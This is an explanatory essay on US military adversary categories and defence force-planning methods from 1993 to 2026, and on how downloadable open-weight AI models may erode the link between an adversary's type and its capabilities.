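# Military adversary categories and the spread of frontier AI

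## Near-peer, rogue state, non-state actor: what the categories mean

Defence planners sort the states and groups they may have to fight or deter into adversary categories. American planning mostly uses three, and other Western governments have borrowed much of the vocabulary. A near-peer adversary is a state whose forces can rival those of the United States, at least in its own region. A rogue state is a weaker hostile state that, in Washington's view, seeks weapons of mass destruction and may not respond to deterrence in the usual way. A non-state actor is an armed, criminal or terrorist group, or an individual, that is not a government. Planners use these categories to decide roughly what to prepare: submarines, long-range missiles and forward bases for a near-peer; missile defences and sanctions for a rogue state; and intelligence work and special forces for a terrorist group.

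For most of the past century, an adversary's type was a fair guide to its abilities, because the most dangerous capabilities required a large state's money, industry and scientists. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes type a less reliable guide, because anyone with suitable hardware can now download models about as capable as those that only a few well-funded companies could offer months earlier. Whether the types still help planners depends first on what the types mean, and their meanings have changed a good deal since the Cold War.

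### Peers and near-peers

A "peer competitor" meant another superpower in 1997, when the Pentagon published its first Quadrennial Defense Review, a study of threats and forces conducted every four years. The Pentagon's analysts expected none to emerge until after 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Projections From the QDR*. They thought more than one regional power would probably have the desire and the means to challenge the United States well before then.

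Four years later RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, tried to define the idea precisely in *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001). A full peer had to have the power and the motivation to confront the United States globally and over a long period, strongly enough to leave the outcome of a conflict in doubt even if the United States used its resources well. A "proto-peer" was a state that could become a peer. The study modelled the contest between a proto-peer and the dominant power, or hegemon, by combining different ways for the proto-peer to accumulate power with different ways for the hegemon to slow it down, to see which combinations led to rivalry. Too confrontational a policy could turn a neutral state into an enemy, and too conciliatory a policy could speed a competitor's growth. The study also tested how much depends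 on whether the hegemon reads its rival correctly. The peer label was therefore partly a forecast from early on, and a government that acts on the forecast can help bring it about.

The Department of Defense has no formal definition of "near-peer", and some writers treat it as another word for proto-peer. The closest official definition is of "peer threat", in *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the U.S. Army's field manual on how it expects to fight. The Army issued a new edition in March 2025. The 2022 edition defines peer threats as adversaries or enemies with the "capabilities and capacity to oppose U.S. forces across multiple domains", meaning land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. They may be able to do so worldwide, or only in a region where they hold an advantage. According to the manual, they have roughly equal combat power to U.S. forces close to the conflict, and cultural ties to a region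 may help them there.

This standard is much lower than RAND's. A country can meet it with no prospect of winning a global war if it can match the American forces that arrive near its borders. In the foreword to the manual's 2017 edition, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Army Operations*, the Army grouped Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as "major regional powers" and judged that such adversaries already had parity or better in some contexts. Iran and North Korea are the usual examples of rogue states, so the regional standard had begun to blur the line between near-peers and rogue states before AI models became a concern.

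The Army ranks states within the upper tier. *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, a paper from its Training and Doctrine Command, calls China the "pacing threat", the adversary against which the force measures its progress, and describes Russia as a near-peer with global reach and a large nuclear arsenal.

### Rogue states

The label "rogue state" came out of the Clinton administration. Anthony Lake, the president's national security adviser, gave the idea its best-known early statement in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He described a handful of regimes as resisting a worldwide movement toward democracy, free markets and civilised conduct, and he wanted the United States to contain and eventually transform them. Iran and Iraq troubled him most, because both defied efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and both bordered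 the Persian Gulf.

"Rogue" soon became the common word, and in practice it meant Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. In *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, a Brookings Institution commentary, O'Sullivan (2000) noted that observers had to infer the definition from that list. The five shared a pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism, disregard for human rights and vocal hostility to the United States. The United States usually responded with sanctions, and in some cases also with covert action or air strikes. The main exception was the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which the United States negotiated steps meant to end North Korea's nuclear programme.

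On 19 June 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced in a radio interview that the government now called rogue states "states of concern". According to the Acronym Institute, she gave the same reasons for concern as before: support for terrorism, missile development and a wish to disrupt the international system. When reporters asked what had changed, her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that "the category has outlived its usefulness", since the countries had begun to evolve in different directions and one policy no longer fitted them all (U.S. Department of State, *Daily Press Briefing*, 2000). He confirmed that the new name covered the same countries but declined to say how many there were. Asked whether Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons two years earlier, was one of them, he said he was not trying to create new categories.

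Bowen's *Rogue States* (2000), an article for the British institute Chatham House, called the change welcome and overdue, and asked how far the planned National Missile Defence system had driven it. The question was fair, because the administration had justified the system by citing rogue states. Boucher insisted that the justification still held. He said the threat came from countries that were developing missiles and did not appear bound by the strategic stability that treaties had created between Washington and Moscow. This was a claim about deterrence, and the administration still made it after dropping the term.

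The softer name lasted less than two years. In his State of the Union address of 29 January 2002, President George W. Bush named North Korea, Iran and Iraq and said that states like these, together with their terrorist allies, formed an "axis of evil". Lake had worried about regimes that would not join the international order, and Bush also warned that such regimes might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. The word "rogue" came back too, and American strategy documents still applied it to Iran and North Korea in 2017.

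### The quarrel over "rogue"

Critics have long argued that "rogue" expresses Washington's disapproval rather than describing a type of state. O'Sullivan made the fullest case. The government never set objective criteria. Lake's formula, that such states show a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world", lets the speaker decide what counts as constructive. One of the four shared behaviours, hostility to the United States, is by definition a relation to Washington. She called the label pejorative rather than analytical, and she thought it did practical harm. By implying that a country was beyond rehabilitation, it made any policy except punishment hard to defend. It encouraged officials to treat unlike countries alike, as when they set out to contain Iran and Iraq together. European allies took it as a sign that Washington preferred to punish. She proposed applying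 the word to behaviour, so that a government could lose the label by ending that behaviour.

Boucher's briefing supports O'Sullivan's point that the category lacked clear criteria, but complicates her point that the label constrained policy. He could not say how many states the category included or why Pakistan fell outside it, so he was not applying criteria. Yet he also said the new wording changed the description and not the policy. When a reporter asked whether the United States would still have to vote against World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans to North Korea, he thought it would, because North Korea was on the official list of state sponsors of terrorism. That list had legal force, unlike the label. Washington had also been bargaining with North Korea since 1994, while the old term was still in use, so the label cannot have constrained policy as tightly as O'Sullivan feared.

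The reply to the critics is that a planner can define a rogue state by its conduct. Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018) did this for a state outside the usual list in the RAND paper *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*. They argued that Russia had attacked its neighbours, annexed territory, backed separatist insurgents, assassinated opponents abroad and interfered in foreign elections, while China had gained influence mostly through trade, investment and development aid. Even people who do not share Washington's view of either government can check such conduct.

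"Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer; China Is a Peer, Not a Rogue" judged whether a country was a peer by the size and likely growth of its economy. In 2017 Russia's economy was $1.58 trillion, slightly larger than South Korea's, while China's was $12.24 trillion, second only to that of the United States. The paper projected that China's military spending would rise from 4.3 times Russia's to 5.7 times by 2040. It therefore concluded that the West could contain Russia with updated versions of the defences, alliances and deterrent threats that had held back the Soviet Union, but could not contain China, and that the main contest with China would be economic.

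Defining a rogue state by its conduct makes the term more than an insult, but it also means that a rogue need not be weak. Russia, for example, has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Peer status is about power and rogue status is about behaviour, so a state could be both, although the paper's title implies otherwise. The dispute with the Army over Russia is largely about which measure to use. Dobbins and colleagues looked at national economies and denied that Russia was even a near-peer, yet they expected it to remain militarily superior to every immediate neighbour except China. That superiority meets most of the Army's regional definition of a peer threat.

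### Non-state actors

The third category, non-state actor, is defined only by exclusion. It covers any adversary that is not a government, from al-Qaeda to a drug cartel to a lone hacker. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual still treats states as the principal actors in the world, but lists terrorists, transnational criminal organisations and hostile cyber actors among those whose growing capacity for mass disruption has "transformed global affairs".

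Before 2001, Pentagon planning treated terrorism mainly as a method that enemies might use, alongside information warfare and weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people, made the group itself an adversary to plan against. Three days later, both houses of Congress voted to let the president use force against the "nations, organizations, or persons" behind the attacks, which allowed him to wage war on a private group as well as on states. During the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq that followed, much of the US Army trained and bought equipment for fighting insurgents for well over a decade. In 2018 the national strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism. In the foreword to the 2022 manual, General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, described a pivot away from "decades of counterinsurgency and counterterrorism"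 toward large-scale combat.

The category continued to expand even as it became a lower priority. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, describes a prolonged American strike campaign against vessels whose crews Washington accused of being "narco-terrorists", a term that classes drug smuggling as terrorism.

The non-state category has never had firm borders with the other two. The March 2025 edition of the Army's manual, quoted at length in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025), limits conventional warfare to nation-states and coalitions of them. It places non-state actors under irregular warfare, which aims to wear down an opponent's legitimacy or will. But in 2014 the group calling itself Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and fought with tanks it had seized, much as a conventional army would. States also work through such groups. Iran maintains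 a network of proxies, and the Army counts proxies and non-state actors among the tools that peer threats use, often while hiding their own involvement.

### Four judgements in one word

Calling an adversary a near-peer, a rogue state or a non-state actor involves judging its strength, its aims, its legal status and whether threats can deter it. The first two correspond to the U.S. Army's definition of a threat, which requires both the capability and the intent to do harm. The Army also draws a legal distinction between an adversary, against which it may have to use force, and an enemy, against which force has been authorised.

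| | Near-peer | Rogue state | Non-state actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Roughly equal to US forces near the conflict | Weaker overall, dangerous through missiles and weapons of mass destruction | Weak in conventional arms, able to disrupt |
| Aims | A regional or world order that suits it better | Regime survival, regional influence, defiance of international norms | Ideological, political or criminal |
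| Deterrence | Expected to work against open war | In doubt | Difficult, since there may be no territory to threaten |
| Legal standing | Sovereign state | Sovereign state, usually under sanctions | Not sovereign; rules vary with the conflict |

The deterrence row is the least reliable. In a passage Maxwell quotes, the Army accepts that combat-ready forces make a large war less likely but make irregular warfare and hostile acts short of war more frequent, because adversaries look for other ways to reach their goals. A near-peer may therefore be deterred from invading a neighbour but hardly at all from sabotage or hacking. Whether deterrence works depends on the act as well as the actor, so a single label for the actor is not enough to describe it.

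Each category combines several judgements about an adversary, which saves time when those judgements usually go together. An analyst who learns that an opponent is a terrorist group, for example, can guess that it has no air force. The category becomes misleading when one judgement changes and the others don't. A militia that obtains a new weapon becomes stronger without becoming a state, acquiring a capital city that others can threaten, or changing its aims. The spread of AI makes this problem more general, because a tool that anyone can copy affects the judgement about strength before the others.

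### Open-weight and closed models

How easily an AI model spreads depends on how its developer releases it. A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse some of them, keep records, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, and anyone can then copy them, run them on private or rented machines and change the model's behaviour by training it further. The developer cannot then recall the copies or enforce safeguards on their use. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are mostly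 closed, but open-weight models have tended to catch up with them within months.

### When a category survives

The categories can still guide decisions even though their boundaries are imprecise. A category is worth keeping if knowing that an adversary belongs to it changes what a planner should buy, where forces should go, or how to deter that adversary.

RAND's 2018 distinction between Russia and China has clear consequences for policy. If the argument was right, the United States needed troops and layered defences along NATO's land borders against Russia, and a much longer economic competition with China across an ocean. The "rogue" label made little difference to policy in 2000. When officials replaced the word, by their own account the missile defence plans, loan votes and remaining sanctions stayed the same, because those depended on missiles, treaties and a statutory list.

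A category can be useful for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a near-peer's intelligence service and a criminal gang can both use the same downloaded model to find flaws in a hospital's software. The hospital needs the same repairs whoever is attacking, so the category doesn't affect what to buy. It still matters for deterrence, because a government can threaten a foreign state's leaders with retaliation but may be able to threaten a gang only with arrest.

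## How a defence plan turns an adversary into forces

A defence ministry needs different ships, tanks and aircraft for different enemies, so planners need a method for getting from an adversary to a budget. The usual American method is threat-based planning, which means sizing forces to defeat named adversaries in specific scenarios. Planners first name an adversary, then write a scenario for a war against it, including where the war starts, how much warning they get and what the enemy wants to seize. Next, they work out which forces would win and decide how many such wars the country must handle at once, a rule called the force-sizing construct. Finally, they add up the forces and compare the cost with the money available.

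The Pentagon tried to rely less on named enemies in its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, but it has named them in every strategy since 2018. An adversary's category matters most at the first two steps, because planners use it to decide what sort of war to imagine, and every later calculation depends on that war.

### The two wars of 1993

The best public example is the Bottom-Up Review of 1993. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, ordered it because the Soviet Union, which had determined the size of American forces for more than four decades, no longer existed. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, the review set the standard for connecting strategy to budgets because Aspin's staff quantified the forces a regional war would need and explained how they had reached those numbers.

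In his *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), Aspin treated aggression by regional powers as the chief new danger. He took Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as the model and attributed such aggression to "rogue leaders" who wanted to dominate their regions and were pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The idea of the rogue state therefore helped set the size of American forces a year before Lake's essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs*.

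Aspin's staff then described the typical enemy mostly by things that an intelligence agency can count. A regional aggressor would have 400,000 to 750,000 people under arms, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks, 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft and 100 to 1,000 Scud-class ballistic missiles, some perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads.

The review concentrated on two scenarios, an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and an attack by North Korea on South Korea. In both, the enemy sent tank-heavy forces against an outnumbered neighbour at short notice, when few American troops were in the region. Aspin chose short notice because the United States had often failed to foresee even large attacks. He presented the scenarios as yardsticks and warned against reading them as predictions. He observed that the United States tended to deter the wars it planned for and to fight others. Most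 of the bases that the American-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991 dated from the 1980s, when planners expected a Soviet invasion through Iran.

The staff divided each war into four phases. American and allied forces would first halt the invasion, mainly with aircraft, long-range missiles and whatever troops could arrive quickly, because lost territory would be harder to retake than to defend. Next they would build up their strength while wearing the enemy down, then launch a counter-offensive. Finally, a smaller force would stay to keep the peace, perhaps one aircraft carrier with its escorts, one or two wings of fighters and a division or less of ground troops.

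The staff derived a "building block" of forces for one war from these phases, using detailed analysis and military judgement. It contained four or five Army divisions, four or five Marine brigades, ten Air Force fighter wings, 100 heavy bombers, four or five carrier groups and special forces. If the first defence failed, the president might send two more Army divisions.

Aspin decided that the United States must be able to win two such wars "nearly simultaneously". One reason was that a second aggressor might seize the chance to attack if one war tied down all American forces. The other was that the second set of forces would be insurance against a single enemy that proved stronger than expected, because it had allies or had found better technology or tactics. For most types of force, the staff doubled the building block.

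| | One war | Two wars | Force planned for 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 active, more than 5 reserve |
| Air Force fighter wings | 10 | 20 | 13 active, 7 reserve |
| Heavy bombers | 100 | 200 | up to 184 |
| Carrier groups | 4–5 | 8–10 | 11 active, 1 reserve and training |

The planned bomber fleet was slightly less than twice the size needed for one war, and Aspin expected scarce aircraft such as the B-2 stealth bomber to move from the first war to the second. The Navy got more carriers than two wars required because it also needed them for peacetime patrols.

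Weaker enemies added almost nothing to the total. The planners wanted about 50,000 people for an intervention against militias and lightly armed troops, but they intended to take them from the same pool, so the country could not mount a large intervention while fighting two wars. They also expected peacekeeping and operations against drug traffickers to have little influence on the size of the general forces. Planners call such tasks lesser included cases, meaning that a force built for the big war should be able to handle them. The assumption is reasonable when a weak enemy is a smaller version of a strong one, but less safe when it can do something different, such as disabling a port from another continent.

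### How the budget shaped the answer

The budget is supposed to come last, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003), Aspin announced a large cut in March 1993 without working out what it would do to the forces. The Joint Staff, the military officers who support the Pentagon's top commanders, then spent the summer trying to fit a credible programme to the smaller budget.

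Their first analysis pointed to a larger force than the budget allowed. The Pentagon responded by proposing "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding off the enemy in the other until reinforcements arrived. Critics attacked the idea, and Aspin switched to a plan to win both wars nearly simultaneously. But the force he announced four months later was much smaller than the one the previous administration had planned. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 20 fighter wings, down from 26.5, and ten active Army divisions, down from twelve.

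The magazine is published by an association that backs the Air Force, which was losing wings, so it had reason to be severe. But Aspin's own report supports part of the complaint. He compared four possible forces, from one that could win a single war to one that could win two and still carry out a smaller operation. The option he chose, for winning two wars, had the same ten active divisions and 20 fighter wings as the option for winning one war while holding off an enemy in another. It added one active carrier, a reserve carrier and better-prepared reserve brigades, and it depended on improvements the Pentagon had yet to complete, including more equipment stored near likely battlefields and more precision weapons against tanks.

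The force-sizing construct was thus partly a political choice. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later reported on the review but did not examine why the Pentagon had chosen to plan for two conflicts. The margin between holding and winning was thin, and with so thin a margin, small changes in what planners assume about an enemy can matter a great deal.

### 2018 and 2022: ranking the rivals

Congress later replaced the Quadrennial Defense Reviews with a National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon writes in classified form and publishes only as a summary. According to CSIS, lawmakers thought the public reviews had avoided hard trade-offs and hoped secrecy would encourage candour. The public documents shrank from an average of 86 pages to 18. They now name the Pentagon's adversaries but reveal very little about its scenarios, its calculations or the number of wars it plans for. When Jim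 Mattis, then the defence secretary, released the first summary in January 2018, BloombergQuint's *Rising Threat From China, Russia Dominate Trump Defense Strategy* noted that it contained little about the structure of the forces or how many conflicts they had to handle.

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) put competition between states ahead of terrorism. It called China and Russia "revisionist powers" that wanted a veto over other countries' decisions, and made long-term competition with them the department's principal priority. It described North Korea and Iran as "rogue regimes" to deter and counter, and terrorist groups as a continuing danger. Analysts called this "2 plus 3", for two great powers and three lesser threats.

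The Pentagon described deterring or defeating a long-term competitor as a fundamentally different task from dealing with the regional adversaries of earlier strategies. In 1993 it had sized the force to fight two mid-sized wars. A war with China would take up most of the force by itself. Since 2018 the Pentagon has sized the force for what CSIS calls "one plus", meaning one major war and a lesser ability to deal with trouble elsewhere.

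In 2022 the Pentagon, under Lloyd Austin, ranked threats by urgency and duration. The Department of Defense's *NDS Fact Sheet* called China the "pacing challenge", the same idea as the Army's pacing threat. It said Russia posed "acute threats" and called North Korea, Iran and violent extremist groups "persistent threats". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Austin explained the term "acute" to reporters by saying that Russia was dangerous after its invasion of Ukraine but could not systematically challenge the United States over the long term. In *Experts React*, a collection of comments from the Stimson Center, a Washington research centre, one contributor welcomed the new labels because they showed which threats to deal with first.

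The 2022 labels cut across the older categories. A hostile state with nuclear weapons and a terrorist group without any were both labelled "persistent". A planner can infer from the label that each requires some long-term effort, but not whether that effort should consist of missile defences or informants.

### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* on 23 January 2026. The Trump administration had renamed the department by executive order, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense. The strategy has four priorities: defending the American homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more, and expanding the defence industry. It surveys threats largely by country, with separate chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It does not use the terms "near-peer", "rogue" or "pacing threat".

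The old types are still recognisable in the descriptions. China is the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century. Russia is a "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members, and the department argued that NATO's members other than the United States could manage it because their economies totalled $26 trillion against Russia's $2 trillion. Dobbins and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018 to argue that Russia was not a peer. Iran is weaker than it has been in decades. North Korea's nuclear forces can increasingly threaten the United States, although much of its conventional army is old or poorly maintained.

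Non-state actors have moved up the department's list of priorities. Under the first priority, which ranks ahead of China, the department promised military options against drug-trafficking "narco-terrorists". It also promised to fight Islamic terrorists, but concentrated on organisations with both the capability and the intent to strike the United States, the two criteria in the Army's definition of a threat.

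The change has affected where ships are deployed more than the size of the force. CSIS estimated that troops on homeland missions, including about 10,000 on the border with Mexico, made up less than 1 per cent of US military personnel. But since summer 2025 the Navy had assembled around a dozen warships in the Caribbean, where it usually kept one or two. These made up about 38 per cent of its strength at sea. A category of adversary can therefore determine where forces go without greatly affecting what the Pentagon buys.

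Missile defence has moved in the opposite direction. For years the American system, based mainly on interceptors in Alaska, was meant to stop a limited attack by Iran or North Korea, not the arsenals of Russia or China. It was perhaps the purchase that depended most directly on the distinction between rogue states and near-peers. The administration now wants a much larger system, Golden Dome, that could defeat big barrages. CSIS cited outside estimates that it would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over two decades. If the Pentagon builds the larger version, the distinction will matter much less to missile defence spending.

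### The simultaneity problem

The Department of War used "simultaneity problem" to mean the possibility of several opponents attacking in different regions, either by agreement or because one saw an opportunity while the United States was busy. Aspin had the same worry and responded by buying forces for a second war. In 2026 the department wanted allies to provide those forces instead. European members of NATO would take the lead against Russia, South Korea would take primary responsibility for deterring the North, and American forces would give "critical but more limited" support. The department also wanted allies to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and related security, the standard NATO had adopted in 2025.

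In 1993 the Pentagon could decide for itself how large the second force should be, but the size now depends on parliaments in Berlin, Warsaw and Seoul. An expert from the Stimson Center praised the strategy for admitting that the United States cannot handle concurrent conflicts alone. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported a Stimson expert's objections that the Pentagon ranked its threats but still implied that it could meet the higher and lower ones together, and that it did not say what would happen if allies spent too little. The commission that Congress appointed to review the 2022 strategy had already concluded that a "one plus" force did not adequately account for simultaneous wars.

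The public text of the 2026 strategy gives no scenario, does not discuss how large the forces should be, and never mentions Taiwan, the island that China claims and that American planners see as the most likely cause of a war between the two countries. CSIS cited reports that a classified guidance document of March 2025 made China the Pentagon's "sole pacing threat" and preventing a quick Chinese seizure of Taiwan its "sole pacing scenario". If those reports are right, planners still use a very pure form of threat-based planning, with one enemy, one place and one objective. CSIS could not tell whether the administration had also written a fuller classified version of the strategy.

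### Technology in the plans and in the threat assessment

Mentions of technology almost disappeared from the Pentagon's public strategy between 2018 and 2026. The word and its relatives appeared 14 times in the first five of the 2018 text's eleven pages. The whole 2026 text contains "technology" and "AI" once each, in a sentence where the department promised to use advances such as AI to increase weapons production. Word counts are a crude measure, and CSIS compared the tone of the 2026 text to a political rally, so a classified paper might cover the subject at length. But the two texts also differ greatly in substance.

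In 2018 the Department of Defense expected new technology, including AI, to reach more actors with "lower barriers of entry", which is nearly the argument now made about open-weight models. Much of this technology would come from commercial companies, so rival states and non-state actors would also have access to it, and this could erode the American advantage in conventional war. The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) included technological power, alongside economic, diplomatic and military power, among the strengths that made China the leading competitor. Both ideas can be true, but they lead planners in different directions, because the 2018 warning applied to every adversary, while treating technology as a measure of Chinese power supports the existing ranking of adversaries.

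The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its *Annual Threat Assessment* two months after the 2026 strategy, with a section on AI ahead of those on military, cyber and nuclear threats. The agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and reported that armed forces had already used it in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They expected it to help design weapons, affect both attack and defence in cyberspace, and make drones more autonomous. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the agencies treated AI less as a separate threat than as something that affects all the others, and gave it far more space than in 2024 or 2025.

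Even so, the section on AI is mostly about competition between great powers. The agencies identified China as the most capable competitor and stressed advanced chips, which few places can make. They did not discuss models that anyone can download. Elsewhere in the assessment, they recognised that capabilities were spreading, and expected drones, commercial satellite images and AI to put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many armed forces. They noted that Ukraine had shown that a country without its own space infrastructure could use commercial and partners' services against an established space power.

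The intelligence agencies can also list threats by what an actor can do, which produces some unfamiliar groupings. They named Pakistan alongside four hostile states, China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as developing missiles that could strike the United States, though the Pentagon's strategy has no chapter on Pakistan. Among cyber threats, they listed ransomware groups, criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, with the same four states as continuing critical threats to American networks and infrastructure. They described China as the most active and persistent of these threats, and said the criminals were switching to faster attacks in larger numbers.

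Readers can easily supply an adversary category that a source leaves out. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The official transcript does not attribute the attack to any country, but Defense One wrongly reported that she had described an operation run by China, the Pentagon's main rival.

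Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led by former NATO secretary general George Robertson, ranked the country's adversaries by name. It called Russia an immediate and pressing threat, China a sophisticated and persistent challenge, and Iran and North Korea regional disruptors. It also urged Britain's armed forces to make much greater use of AI and autonomous systems. Planners can therefore name specific states without neglecting technology. But the AI recommendation was mostly about what Britain's own forces should adopt, and planners also have to ask what the same tools would do for each adversary.

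### Where a downloadable model enters the calculation

A freely available model would change some steps in defence planning more than others. It cannot supply the navy and army that the hardest scenarios still require. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion of Taiwan as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure, and a militia could not attempt one just by obtaining a model. It is therefore still sensible to start from a named adversary when planning the tanks, ships and aircraft that take up much of a defence budget.

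Naming adversaries is more vulnerable. A planner who begins with four hostile states will treat a criminal group only as a lesser included case, which is safe only while the group's best attack is weaker than the states' attacks. This assumption is most doubtful in cyber operations, and the intelligence agencies already list both kinds of attacker together.

In the scenario, AI could shorten the warning and enlarge the battlefield. Satellites can detect divisions massing on a border, but not a model running on a private server. The 1993 plan also depended on moving forces quickly from the United States, with most of the heavy equipment going by sea. The U.S. Intelligence Community expected that, if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. If a regional power could use an open-weight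 model to cause similar disruption, American reinforcements would arrive later and the invader would take more ground in the first phase. The planner would then need more forces for the counter-offensive or more equipment stored abroad beforehand, even if the enemy had no more tanks than before.

The calculation of forces has a related weakness, because Aspin's staff measured an enemy by its soldiers, tanks, aircraft and missiles. If software improves an army's targeting or helps it keep its equipment working, the army fights better but those totals do not change. Planners can allow for this by raising their estimate of the enemy's quality, as they have long done for training and leadership, but they then need to know how much a particular army gains from an AI model, which is harder to observe than its number of tanks.

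A shared technology may cause the most trouble when planners decide how many wars to prepare for at once. Aspin counted the second war's forces as insurance against an adversary that proved unexpectedly strong. This works well if surprises come one at a time. If Iraq had turned out much stronger than planned, commanders could have used the forces meant for Korea. But an open-weight model becomes available to every government on the same day, and if it helped two hostile armies at once, commanders would need the reserve in both places. The danger is smaller if most armies are slow to make use of such a model, because the surprises would still come one at a time.

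Adversaries can also create a simultaneity problem without an alliance. The intelligence agencies thought that talk of "adversary alignment" exaggerated the cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which was mostly bilateral and limited by their differing interests. That is reassuring about a coordinated attack in several regions, but less so about opportunists. A ransomware group could attack American ports during a war in Asia without knowing anything about Beijing's plans. Its attack would not require another division, but it would occupy cyber defenders who were also needed for the war.

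Budgeting is the slowest part of the process. In 1993 the Air Force planned to start buying the F-22 fighter in 1997 and to have it in service in 2003, ten years after the review. Aspin already wanted shorter procurement cycles, because weapons were entering service with technology a decade old. The U.S. Intelligence Community says both sides in Ukraine now devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so an adversary could gain access to several new generations of AI after a planner estimates its strength but before the resulting aircraft enters service.

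## Planning against capabilities instead of named enemies

On 30 September 2001, the Pentagon announced that it would stop building its forces around particular enemies. In the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, called the old method threat-based and the new one capabilities-based, meaning that forces would be sized against ways of fighting that any adversary might adopt. He wanted planners to concentrate on "how an adversary might fight" and to worry less about who the adversary would be or where the war would happen. His staff had largely finished the review before al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September.

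Rumsfeld's case depended on what planners can know about a war decades away. The Department of Defense conceded that it could not predict which country, group of countries or non-state actor would threaten the United States by then, but thought it could anticipate the weapons and tactics such an enemy might use. In *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (2001), a Pentagon news story, an official said that people could imagine how danger might reach them, but not always where it would come from. Enemy capabilities were hard to predict too. The department admitted in the review that the United States had recently misjudged how fast other states were developing missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and doubted that it would judge their progress accurately in future.

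### The 2001 force-sizing rule

The review replaced the two-war rule of 1993 with a longer list of requirements. American forces had to defend the United States and deter attacks in four regions: Europe, Northeast Asia, the Middle East and Southwest Asia, and the coasts and islands from south of Japan to the Bay of Bengal. They also had to swiftly defeat aggression in two overlapping major conflicts while carrying out a limited number of smaller operations. The president could go further in one of the two major conflicts and order a decisive victory, which might include occupying the enemy's territory or replacing its government.

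The biggest change was that the Department of Defense now sized the force explicitly for small operations, which Aspin's planners had treated as lesser included cases. The new sizing included a "rotational base", the extra units an armed force needs at home to keep one unit deployed abroad for years.

The forces hardly changed. The department started from the existing structure, with the same ten active Army divisions that Aspin had planned and twelve aircraft carriers. It tested this force against several combinations of scenarios and judged the risk moderate, though high for some combinations of major wars and smaller operations. It also promised to keep the ability to defeat aggression in Northeast and Southwest Asia, where the Korean and Iraqi scenarios of 1993 had been set. The new method was mostly meant to influence what the Pentagon would buy next.

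### From a list of wars to a list of purchases

Rumsfeld's report described the method's aim but gave few details of how to apply it. Paul Davis worked out the steps in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a RAND study for the Pentagon. He stressed that planners had to choose within a budget, because nobody could afford to prepare for everything.

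A planner first lists plausible wars, each described in a few words, to broaden the planner's imagination. Davis listed fifteen, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, an American invasion to change a rogue state's government, and operations against drug lords in Latin America. The planner then looks for difficult missions that recur across the list. Davis chose seven, such as halting an invasion quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers and attacking terrorist strongholds. He left out missions that the armed services would prepare for without prompting from the defence secretary, such as the Air Force gaining control of the air.

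Next, the planner identifies the components a mission needs to succeed. To halt an invading army, commanders need working communications and surveillance, forces and supplies in the region, a way past the enemy's air defences, and weapons that can destroy a moving army. The planner lists the need to get past air defences without specifying how, since stealth aircraft, long-range missiles or attacks on the enemy's radars could all meet it.

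The planner then tests different forces under thousands of combinations of circumstances. For the halting mission, Davis reduced these to five variables. In simplified form, they are related like this:

halt distance = V × (T + Z ÷ (N × k))

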